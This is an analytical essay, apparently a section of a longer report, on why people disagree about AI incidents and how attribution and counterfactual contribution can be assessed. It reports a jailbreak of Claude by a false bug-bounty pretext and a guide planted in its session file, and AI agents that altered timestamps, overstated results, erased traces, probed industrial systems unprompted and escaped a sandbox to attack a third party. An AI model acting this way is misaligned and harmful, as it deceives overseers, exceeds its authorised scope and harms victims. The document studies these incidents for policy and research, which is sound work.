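Neither has reasoned badly. Before the announcement they agreed about everything to do with AI and differed only about the company. Jaynes thought this was why public debates so often fail to converge. In a passage that Stults reproduces in *Converging and diverging views* (2009), Jaynes points out that people hear somebody's claim that an event occurred rather than observing the event itself. Scientists can agree quickly because they trust their colleagues' reports, whereas in politics people expect deception from nearly everyone.

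Jaynes also held that if we think deception is more probable than the claim being true, hearing the claim will make us believe it less. An anonymous commenter on Stults's page objects that even a deceitful opponent is slightly more likely to assert something if it is true, so hearing a claim should never make us believe it less.

The commenter is right that Jaynes's condition is not enough. Jaynes put the probability of telepathy at about one in ten billion. If the prior probability of deception in the card experiment was one in a thousand, the report would make deception almost certain, but it would also raise the probability of telepathy to about one in ten million. "Never" is too strong, though. If Paul believed that companies hide real accidents and announce invented ones, he would think an announcement more likely when there had been no accident, so hearing one should lower his belief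 in the danger.

Distrust can also grow out of the disagreement itself. In the simulated communities of *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), agents give less credence to evidence the more the opinions of the person reporting it differ from their own. In one variant, they ignore a report once their trust in it falls to the probability they gave the evidence before hearing it. In the related model of *Scientific Polarization* (2017), groups polarize even though all the evidence they share is unbiased. For sceptics, an accurate report from an organisation that campaigns for a treaty may therefore have a ratio close to 1.

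In these examples, distrust mostly weakens the effect of a report. The same evidence can also move readers' beliefs in opposite directions, as Jern and colleagues show with an unfinished game of chess. Alice and Bob agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Smith is the worse one.

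Jern and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. They have to differ on some further factor, such as who is playing white. When the researchers simulated situations with such a factor, using random probabilities, the two people moved further apart in 5% to 12% of cases, so rational divergence is uncommon but not extremely rare. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that public information can push rational people lastingly apart on several questions at once, but that rational updating rules out some stronger forms of polarization.

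### Is a warning shot only a conclusion?

Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is a conclusion and not an observation. People call an incident a disaster if it does serious damage, and a warning only if nothing very bad happened. Gwern thinks the idea is circular in practice, because people who ask for a warning shot are asking for an event that will convince them, without saying what it would look like.

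Gwern also expects early warnings to look feeble. An AI system that tries to deceive people and fails will seem incompetent or even sweet, like a small child who threatens to kill somebody. Adults can laugh at the child because they know how children normally grow up, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AI. Some people conclude from the near misses of the Cold War that nuclear war was close, and others that it was never going to happen. Inquiries into industrial accidents often find earlier warnings that staff had come to accept because no harm had followed.

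An experiment on nuclear power supports Gwern's central point. As Jern and colleagues recount, Plous (1991) had supporters and opponents read the same description of a real breakdown that safety measures had contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that both could have been reasoning properly. The breakdown fits the expectations of someone who thinks that safe plants have breakdowns and contain them, and also of someone who thinks that only unsafe plants have breakdowns. A likelihood ratio always depends on expectations as well as on the event.

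That is a serious problem for the hope that an incident's features can force agreement, because people whose expectations are flexible enough can fit any set of features to them. Gwern goes further and concludes that there will be no warning shots at all. This does not follow, because people who committed beforehand to what the evidence would mean can still find a conclusion hard to avoid.

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives an example from its author's own life. While living in Rome, the author ate pizza several times a week, knew it was unhealthy and felt fine. Then a routine blood test showed a high level of triglycerides, a type of fat, and the author changed diet almost immediately. Nothing bad had happened, and Gwern says people can always shrug off that type of event. This result was hard to shrug off because doctors had already decided what counts as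 high, based on what happened to many earlier patients. There is no such record of AI systems that went on to cause a catastrophe, so any scale for AI incidents rests much more on judgement.

Even so, advocates and sceptics could write down their probabilities in advance, as Ines and Paul did, which would remove the circularity and constrain both sides. Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization* that, under the standard theory, a person's present opinion has to match their estimate of their future rational opinion. If an attack would raise Ines's probability from 5% to 51%, five years without one must lower it to about 2.6%. A sceptic cannot plan to explain away every possible incident while claiming to be open to evidence, and an advocate cannot count both an attack and its absence as support. Dorst thinks the standard theory is too strict, because people can often predict which way their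 opinions will shift and he believes this can be rational. It is still a fair rule for a public argument.

Determined doubters have sometimes given way, too. When the French mathematician Laplace was young, he and other educated people dismissed stones falling from the sky as folklore. According to Jaynes, they changed their minds after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that Biot and other French scientists could study. People also doubted Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst at first when they announced a method of analysing signals that was better than the existing one by orders of magnitude, so the two gave away their programs and let doubters try the method on data of their own choosing. The doubters didn't have to start trusting the people who made the claim in either case.

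The features of an AI incident can work in the same way, by removing explanations that a particular sceptic would otherwise fall back on. How far people move still depends on the probability they start with. A firm sceptic at 1% would need a ratio of 396 to reach 80%, so all the alternative explanations together, including those nobody has thought of, could make the incident no more than about 0.25% likely. With a ratio of 20, this sceptic would go from 1% to 17%, which may be enough to act on, depending on the stakes. An advocate who starts at 60% and accepts the same ratio would go to 97%. Both would move towards the claim, but the gap between them would grow from 59 percentage points to 80.

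## Attribution to AI

In July 2026, Hugging Face could see that AI agents had broken into its servers, but five days passed before anyone could say whose they were. Attribution involves three questions: whether an AI system carried out the harmful acts, which system it was and who ran it, and whether a person directed it. Investigators often answer these at different times and from different evidence.

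If nobody can show that an AI system acted, an ordinary hack is enough to explain the incident. If the system is unknown, nobody can examine it or test similar systems for the same behaviour. If a person gave the orders, a sceptic can treat the incident as a crime committed with a new tool and ask for better policing.

### Where the evidence is

Companies that sell access to AI models usually run them on their own computers, so they can log each customer's request and the answer or command the model returns. An investigator can use these logs to answer all three questions, because they record the model, the account and the person's instructions. But the company may not have kept the logs, or may not want to publish them.

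The account used in an attack can also mislead investigators about who carried it out. In its *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security firm, describes a criminal operation called Bissa Scanner that collected login keys for AI services from hacked websites. The researchers expect criminals to use such keys to make later attacks appear to come from the legitimate account holder. An authentic log would then correctly identify the model but link the attack to the account holder instead of the criminal.

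The victim has a different record, which shows what commands ran on its machines, when they ran and where they came from. Fast adaptation is a better sign of AI than speed alone, because ordinary scripts are also fast. An intruder that meets an unexpected error and runs new code written for that error a few seconds later is probably neither a person typing nor a prewritten script. But Check Point Research found that commands from AI look enough like skilled human work to get past the tools that watch for odd behaviour. Every operation in its digest came to light through attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, not through the victims' own defences. Hugging Face, however, recognised AI agents from its own records that July.

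The attacker's computers hold the best evidence that outsiders are likely to get: prompts, settings, transcripts of the agents' work, and sometimes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). Investigators can compare recovered weights directly with published ones. If they find only a transcript, they can still test whether a model that anyone can download is likely to have written it. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, so investigators can calculate the probability that each suspected model would have given to the words in the transcript. If the model that wrote the transcript typically gives each word a probability 10% higher than another model does, the likelihood ratio over 100 words is 1.1^100, or almost 14,000.

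This test needs the full prompt, it is less reliable if the operator has retrained the model, and only the company can run it on a closed model. It also shows only which model wrote the words. A person could carry out an attack by hand, ask a model for a convincing transcript, and leave it on a server for investigators to find. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted traces in their malware that imitated North Korean hacking tools, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A forged transcript from a commercial model would be easier to expose, because the company's logs should contain the same conversation.

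Agents sometimes remove evidence of their actions. OpenAI agents that had got into Australian government websites tried to erase the traces of their activity, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026). Asymmetric Security, the firm that investigated, could not determine whether the agents did this deliberately. Human administrators routinely delete temporary files without meaning to hide anything, and this leaves the same gap in the record as deliberate concealment.

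Proving that a person was involved is much easier than proving that nobody was. A single recovered instruction can show involvement, but ruling it out takes a nearly complete record, which usually only the system's developer or operator has. The degree of human direction also varies, from approving every command to setting a goal in the evening and reading the results the next morning.

### Mexico, Taiwan and Minnesota

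Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much the evidence can vary.

| Case | Did an AI system act? | Which system? | Did a person direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes, according to the developer | Claude | Yes; the developer linked them to China |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Yes | Claude, with GPT-4.1 | Yes, but nobody has identified them |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Yes | Known agent software, unknown model | Yes, but accounts differ on how closely |
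| Minnesota water systems, July 2026 | Not established | Not established | Officials suspected Iran-linked groups |

The evidence for the espionage campaign is one company's account. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the hackers' software broke attacks into small technical tasks and had Anthropic's model Claude carry them out without direct human involvement in the details. Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring. It published no technical traces that other investigators could look for, and independent researchers disputed the disclosure, as Check Point Research recounts.

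The Mexican breach, a few months later, left much better evidence. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, were looking for hacker activity when they found the attacker's long conversations with Claude in publicly available material, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit published its first findings in February 2026 and a detailed report in April. The material came from servers the attacker controlled and covers a campaign against nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Check Point Research reports that 1,088 prompts from the attacker led to 5,317 commands by AI over 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session, so a person was directing the work throughout, even if Claude entered most of the commands.

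The conversations also show how the attacker got Claude to help. Claude refused at first. The attacker pretended to be looking for security flaws for a reward, and pasted a long guide to breaking into systems into a file that Claude reads at the start of every session. In later sessions, Claude followed the guide without further persuasion. After gaining full control of one server, Claude altered the timestamps there without being asked. Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data, and the attacker used the results to give Claude new tasks.

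Other firms reached similar conclusions. Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, examined more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, identifies Claude as the main technical executor. The attacker chose the campaign, but inside the network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Claude itself singled out a server as a possible route to the industrial equipment, in which the attacker had shown no earlier interest. Claude then tried to guess the password but failed.

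Trend Micro, another security firm, matched the published details to a group it was already tracking. It counted six government bodies instead of nine, but its count covered only nine days. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved, according to a report that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic therefore accepted that the attacker had used its model, and a company is unlikely to make up a claim that brings it bad publicity.

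Even this record did not settle everything at the lowest level of agreement. Dataconomy reports that the state government of Jalisco and Mexico's electoral institute both denied that anyone had breached their systems. Both had an obvious reason to deny it, but an agent's claim that it succeeded is not proof that it did. Anthropic found that during the 2025 campaign Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have working passwords when it did not. Investigators therefore also need an agency's own records to know what the attacker took from it.

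The Taiwan case also came to light because the attackers left their files exposed. Dream, an Israeli AI security company, found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files, according to CyberScoop. The files documented a four-day operation in July 2026 against an Asian government that Dream would not name. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Taiwan's government confirmed an attack a day after Dream published its research. During the operation, up to eight agents at a time mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records.

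The files leave little doubt that AI agents acted, but the model behind them is unknown, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. Dream could identify only the agent software, OpenClaw and Hermes. These are freely available programs that turn a language model into an agent, and they work with many models. The operators of Bissa Scanner ran OpenClaw with Claude. Hackers with suspected links to Kazakhstan ran Hermes mainly with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026). Investigators therefore cannot tell from the agent software which company, if any, might have logs.

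Accounts also differ on how much people did in the Taiwan hacking campaign. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN story, reports that the agents decided what to do next without human intervention. Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents, and CyberScoop reports that the campaign needed significant human work. These accounts could all be accurate if people built the system and stepped in between attacks, while the agents chose the individual moves.

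The attackers' identity is even less certain. Messages connected with the hacking tool were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the stolen data was in the Traditional script used in Taiwan, according to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. Dream identified only a Chinese-language operator and named no state or group, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*. That caution seems sensible, because Singapore also uses Simplified Chinese and anyone with a language model can now write it fluently.

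In Minnesota, even AI's involvement is a guess. The state's IT agency said a "coordinated cyberattack" targeted more than 30 community water systems there on 26 and 27 July 2026 (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). The agency knew of no city asking residents to change their water use. Public attention then turned to who was responsible. American authorities were looking into Iranian hackers (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*). A memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but offered no direct evidence of a link (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). On 20 August, Iran-linked groups were still only suspects (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*).

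Nobody has confirmed that AI played any part in the Minnesota attack, but the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that it played none. Suppose 80% of attacks using AI leave no recognisable trace of it, and attacks without AI never leave such a trace. Finding no trace then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which lowers a 50% probability of AI involvement to 44%. The case therefore cannot support advocates' claims about what AI does or sceptics' claim that hackers manage well enough without it.

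### Open-weight models and biological harm

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where no company can see the prompts or cut off access. If an attacker then wipes the computer, the victim's records may be the only evidence left. Check Point Research reproduces an underground forum post that recommends running open models at home to avoid monitoring.

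The cases that investigators solve tend to involve careless attackers. The suspected Kazakhstan-linked group left a server exposed, with more than a dozen gigabytes of stolen documents, hacking tools and records of the agent's work. Researchers at CloudSEK, a security firm in Singapore, learned from it that the operator gave the agent orders in Russian, sometimes from a phone. A more careful group would have left no such record, so the documented cases probably understate how often hackers use open models.

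Open weights do have one advantage for investigators. Once investigators know which model an attacker used, anyone can run it on the same task and see whether it behaves the same way. With a closed model, outsiders need the company's permission, and the company may already have withdrawn that version.

AI's role is harder to prove in biological harm than in a cyberattack. In a cyberattack, an AI system may run the harmful commands itself, and each command can leave a record. In the biological case that people worry about most, AI gives advice or designs, and a person does the laboratory work weeks or months later. The resulting pathogen may carry no sign of the advice. Investigators would have to show that the outbreak was not natural, find out who made the pathogen, establish that this person used AI, and identify the system. If they were 80% sure of each step, given the ones before it,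 they would be only 41% sure of the whole account.

A provider's logs would help with the last two steps if they existed. But some providers keep conversations for long only if their safety filters flagged them, and a filter that failed to stop someone from getting help with a pathogen may well have failed to flag the conversation. A cautious attacker could also spread the questions over several accounts and models so that no single conversation looked alarming, or use an open-weight model.

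COVID-19 shows how long an inquiry can stay stuck on the first of those steps. The pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and governments and scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from infected animals or from a laboratory accident in Wuhan. In June 2025 an expert group set up by the World Health Organization concluded that most of the available evidence favoured infected animals. The group could not exclude a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information the group had requested: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. American intelligence agencies lacked the same information and also disagreed. By early 2025 the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, while several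 other agencies had leaned towards natural exposure, most of them with low confidence.

Millions of deaths did not produce an answer, because the size of the harm does not reveal its cause. The size may even have made the answer harder to get, since whoever holds the evidence can expect blame in proportion to the damage and so has more reason to withhold it. An AI company whose model had helped to start a pandemic would have a similar incentive.

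### How scientists settled the cause of the ozone hole

A different kind of dispute ended within about two years. In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, was thinning dramatically every southern spring. Scientists disagreed about the cause. Some blamed chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Others thought changed winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below. A third group suspected nitrogen compounds that formed high in the atmosphere when the sun was unusually active.

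Each theory predicted something different about the air inside the hole. If chlorine was destroying the ozone, the air should contain a lot of chlorine monoxide, a by-product of the reaction. If the wind theory was right, the air should be rising, and if the sun was responsible, the air should be rich in nitrogen oxides. In August and September 1987, NASA and its partners flew instruments into the hole from Punta Arenas in southern Chile, some of them on a converted spy plane at an altitude of about 18 kilometres.

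They found more than a hundred times the usual amount of chlorine monoxide. It was already abundant in late August, while most of the ozone was still there. By mid-September, ozone had dropped steeply in the same places where chlorine monoxide rose, and this pattern held even for small local variations along the flight path. Nitrogen oxides were scarce and the air was not rising. The wind theorists were right that weather mattered, because the polar winds trap the cold air in which the reactions take place, but winds alone could not explain the loss.

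The scientists studying the ozone hole had two advantages that the investigators of COVID-19 lacked. Nobody owned the evidence, and the hole came back every spring, so they could return with instruments chosen to distinguish between the theories. An AI incident usually happens once, on computers that someone owns. The closest equivalent would be to write down the rival explanations and then run the same agents again under the same conditions. If a person was steering the agents, for example, they should not repeat the attack when nobody is steering them.

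Most scientists who had favoured the other theories accepted the result. The chemical company DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, took longer. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told American senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a large scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had been working on substitutes, which must have made the evidence easier to accept. A few people never accepted it. In September 1995 the physicist S. Fred Singer told Congress that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion.

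## Counterfactual contribution

A sceptic can accept every command in the record of the Mexican breach and still think that the attacker would have got in without Claude, since criminals stole government data long before language models existed. Even conclusive proof that an attacker used AI does not show that AI made a difference. To rule out the possibility that the attacker would have succeeded anyway, investigators have to estimate what would have happened without AI, which nobody observed.

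### The but-for test

Courts have the same problem. A person who claims damages usually has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's action. In *Probabilities of causation*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl expresses this test mathematically as the "probability of necessity", which is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.

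Nobody can rerun history with the AI taken out, so researchers compare groups of cases instead. If p1 is the probability of the harm with AI and p0 is its probability without AI, then:

attributable fraction = 1 − p0/p1

Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it. Of 10,000 attempts with AI, 300 succeed, and 200 of those would have succeeded anyway, so the attributable fraction is 1 − 2/3, or a third. If we know only that a successful attacker used AI, it is twice as likely that the attack would have succeeded without AI as that it would have failed.

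If AI raises the chance of success for a harder attack from 0.1% to 2%, then 200 of 10,000 attempts would succeed with AI, compared with 10 without it. The fraction of successes attributable to AI is therefore 95%.

AI adds one percentage point in the easier case and 1.9 in the harder one. That difference is not huge, but the fractions are far apart, mainly because people rarely manage the harder attack unaided. An incident of a kind that ordinary criminals already carry out will therefore score poorly on this feature, even if AI did all the work. AI has to more than double the risk to meet the civil standard of "more probable than not".

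The attributable fraction equals Pearl's probability of necessity if two conditions hold. The first, exogeneity, means that cases with and without AI don't differ in any other way that affects the outcome. This fails if the most skilled hackers adopt AI first, because AI users will then succeed more often even if AI doesn't help them. The second, monotonicity, means that AI never prevents a harm that would have happened without it. This can fail if a chatbot invents a password and the attacker loses time trying it, or if police use a company's logs to find the attacker.

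If only the first condition holds, the fraction is a minimum for the probability of necessity. In the easier case above, AI might have thwarted every attack that would have succeeded without it, while making a different 3% succeed. AI would then have been necessary for every success, although the success rate rose by only one percentage point. The 2% and 3% figures alone are compatible with any probability of necessity from a third to 100%.

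### How climate scientists used the fraction

In the summer of 2003, a heatwave killed tens of thousands of people in Europe. Hot summers also happened before industrialization, so someone who doubted that greenhouse gases mattered could say that this one would have happened anyway. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) estimated how much human influence had changed the odds of such a summer.

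Stott and colleagues first defined the event as a summer in which the average temperature over a large part of Europe exceeded a threshold. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a summary of the science by the UN's climate panel, gives the threshold as 1.6°C above the average for 1961 to 1990. Since records began in 1851, Europe had crossed it only in 2003. The researchers then used a climate model to estimate the probability of such a summer with and without human influence. Their average estimate of the attributable fraction was 0.75, meaning human influence had made such a summer four times as likely. They were more than 90% confident that it had at least doubled the risk.

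In *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) applied Pearl's theory to the 2003 European heatwave. For illustration, they assumed that such a summer comes once in 1,250 years without human emissions and once in 125 years with them. The probability of necessity is then 90%. The probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding the cause would produce the event in a case where both were absent, is only 0.7%, because such summers are rare even in a warmer climate.

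The result changes if the event is defined as "at least one such summer in 200 years". On the same assumptions, its probability is about 15% without emissions and 80% with them, and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both near 80%. An AI incident can also be defined narrowly or broadly. AI could be necessary for both "this break-in at this agency in January" and "at least one break-in of this kind within five years", but close to sufficient only for the second.

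In *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, Hannart and Naveau (2017) say that a judge assigning responsibility for a past event needs the probability of necessity, while the probability of sufficiency is more relevant to a policymaker trying to prevent the next one. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues think policymakers need both. Policymakers can use necessity to estimate how much harm they would avoid by removing the cause, and sufficiency to estimate how much to expect if they leave it in place. So an advocate who proves that AI was necessary for one attack has given a court what it needs, but a treaty negotiator would also need evidence of sufficiency.

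Climate scientists could make these estimates because they could run physical models with and without greenhouse gases, but the estimates were imprecise. In the analysis that Hannart, Pearl and colleagues used, such summers came once every 350 to 2,500 years without human influence and once every 100 to 1,000 years with it. Statisticians have to guess how the probabilities continue beyond the range of past observations, a problem that *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) examines. Nobody has a comparable simulation of the world without AI. The nearest substitute is to give AI to some people and not to others.

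### Trials of AI's help to attackers

Researchers call the resulting change in what people can do "uplift", although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using the term as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Most of the good trials concern biology, and their results vary widely.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Four of the 77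 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 40% and 19%, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate implies an attributable fraction of about 30%, but the range allows for a fraction as high as 62% and for AI having made people less likely to succeed.

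Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

AI helped far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, so about 76% of their correct answers depended on AI. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better still. Together, the two trials suggest that AI in 2025 was much better at supplying knowledge than at teaching people to work with their hands.

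Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger study of planning, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 non-experts write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model, and others had only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers' standard was an improvement that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least improvement. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer met the standard in a second test.

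In all four fields, though, the experts rated some of the model's instruction as good as a specialist teacher's, from 19% in the lowest field to 69% in the highest. Expert-level help from AI therefore made little measurable difference in three of the four fields. A report that a chatbot gave expert advice to a terrorist would be alarming, but it would not show how far the terrorist could have got with a search engine.

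The evidence on hacking is thinner. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) follows 41 entrants in a live hacking contest who worked with an AI assistant, while AI agents attempted the same problems separately. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes one student with no hacking experience who used AI agents to attempt problems from a national competition. Both show how people work with AI, but neither gives a good estimate of p0, the success rate of similar people without AI.

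### From a trial to a single event

Random assignment addresses the worry that the participants who used AI were more skilled to begin with, but a trial's average result may still not apply to a particular attacker. Most of these participants were novices following rules, whereas a real attacker may be an expert, have months to work, and use a model far better than those of mid-2025.

Trials of this size also cannot measure the cases that matter most. If AI raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 2%, as in the harder case above, it would be responsible for 95% of the successes. But in a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', there would be about a one in five chance that nobody in either group would succeed and the researchers would see no difference between them.

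Even an average effect of exactly zero would not prove that AI was irrelevant to a particular success. If AI misled some people who would otherwise have succeeded and helped an equal number who would otherwise have failed, the groups with and without AI would have the same average score. Sceptics can cite a null result against the claim that AI generally helps attackers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI helped the one attacker investigators have caught.

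To agree on how much AI contributed to an attack, opponents need a record of where the attacker was stuck and what AI changed. The Mexican conversations contain one example, in which Claude tried, unprompted, to reach the water utility's industrial equipment. That attempt probably would not have happened without AI, but it failed, so it contributed nothing to the harm.

### Without which AI?

The probability p0 is always the probability without something, and the result can depend almost entirely on what is removed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes trials with a control group as a direct way to measure "marginal uplift", or what access to a model adds. Hong and colleagues blocked their control group from all AI, including AI summaries in search results. This measures what AI as a whole adds rather than what one company's model adds,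 since an attacker denied that model would use another company's.

Suppose an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time without AI, 1.9% with models that anyone can download, and 2% with the best commercial model. That model's seller can truthfully say that its product accounts for only 5% of the successes (1 − 1.9/2 = 0.05), even though AI as a whole accounts for 95%. If six companies sold equally good models, removing any one model would not change the success rate.

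The same thing can happen over time. If each new model raises the success rate by a fifth over the one before, its attributable fraction is 17%, which its developer may reasonably call modest. After ten such models, the success rate is more than six times the original rate, and AI's attributable fraction is 84%.

This matters for the fourth level of agreement, the claim that national law and liability cannot contain the danger. A court that strictly applied the but-for test to one developer at a time might find none of them responsible for a harm that AI as a whole had made likely. Advocates can cite this to argue for rules that cover all developers at once. But such rules would not remove models that people have already downloaded, so the baseline for a treaty should also be the world as it would have been under the treaty, not a world without AI. In the example, rules that kept only the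 best commercial model off the market would have prevented 5% of the successes. To prevent 95%, states would have had to act before anyone released the downloadable models.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten cases. The first criterion is whether AI was a cause. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin did not meet it, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology.

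The but-for test worked less well for the sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok made of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues found that they could not determine whether the harm from a single interaction would have happened without Grok. Someone with editing software could have made almost any one of those images, though surely not thousands every hour. They therefore grouped the images and judged the harm as a whole.

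### When nobody intended the harm

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face had no human attacker. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to break in, so the probability of the intrusion without AI was practically zero, and AI's attributable fraction is practically 100%. Booth reports that observers called it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared.

But if OpenAI had contained its agents, there would have been no intrusion either, so the attributable fraction for failed containment is also close to 100%. The two figures can add up to nearly 200% because each is the part of the risk that would disappear if only that cause were removed, not a share of the blame.

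Pearl (2019) works through a simpler case in *Sufficient Causes*. Someone strikes a match and a fire breaks out. The fire needed both the match and the oxygen in the room, yet people say the match caused it. One reason is sufficiency. Oxygen is nearly always present, so striking a match will usually start a fire, whereas adding oxygen to a room will start one only in the rare case that someone is striking a match there. A second reason is that a person who strikes a match ought to expect oxygen, while nobody expects homeowners to pump out the oxygen in case someone strikes a match.

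Whether the agents' behaviour or the faulty sandbox counts as the cause, rather than a background condition, depends on which was rarer. If 90% of sandboxes have holes that a capable agent can find, but only 5% of agents would attack a third party once outside, the agents' behaviour is the cause. If those percentages were reversed, the cause would be the hole in the sandbox.

This creates a difficulty for sceptics who say the hole was the real cause. They are treating agents that are ready to attack as a normal background condition in Pearl's sense, like oxygen, which is close to what advocates fear. METR's findings suggest that such readiness was common in that test. A sceptic can still reply that it is common only among agents set to hacking tasks with the safety filters off. That would be a much narrower danger, and people can check the claim by testing agents on other work.

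Foreseeability counts more clearly against OpenAI. The company was measuring how well its agents could break into systems, so it should have expected them to test their own containment. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues on these grounds that the incident was a failure of security operations and not a result about what AI can do. Horatau, a security engineer, points out that browser makers assume someone will eventually break their sandboxes, and add further defences for when that happens. The research firm Forrester blames the incident on reduced refusals and failed containment but also stresses that no human directed the models, and it does not treat these as competing explanations.

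People who do choose a cause often pick the one their preferred remedy would remove. Advocates want limits on what companies may build, so they point to the agents. Many sceptics think liability and better security are enough, so they point to the company. Nguyen and colleagues, who are not sceptics, also point to the company. Both sides can have their facts right, so neither will be moved by more evidence that the other's cause was necessary.

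It would help more to compare what the company did with reasonable care, as negligence law generally does, than with perfect containment, which would have prevented the intrusion by definition. The agents got out through a flaw that nobody had known about, and a careful company might have had the same flaw. But a careful company would probably also have had a second line of defence, and it would have taken the warnings of May and June more seriously. If there is a 90% chance that reasonable care would have stopped the attack, the probability that negligence was a necessary cause is also 90%. That probability would be close to zero for an attack by agents whose containment met a standard that the critics had endorsed beforehand, and the company would be much harder to blame.

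Testing the agents' contribution requires a similar comparison, with differently trained agents instead of no agents. OpenAI could put such agents into a copy of the faulty sandbox, connected to an imitation of Hugging Face, and give them the same impossible tasks. If they also attacked, the original agents' training would be a poor explanation for the July intrusion. If none of them did, that training was probably a necessary cause too, and the intrusion would be weaker evidence about AI agents in general.

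## Spontaneous or staged origin

In 2026 Anthropic ran a simplified version of that experiment. It gave AI models a hacking task with no honest solution, an imitation of Hugging Face, and a message board where other agents had seemingly left instructions for attacking the imitation site. Anthropic reports in an assessment of four of its own incidents that none of the eight commercial models attacked the site. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. This is some evidence that the agents' training was a necessary cause of the July intrusion, although a simplified copy may not elicit the same behavior as the real site.

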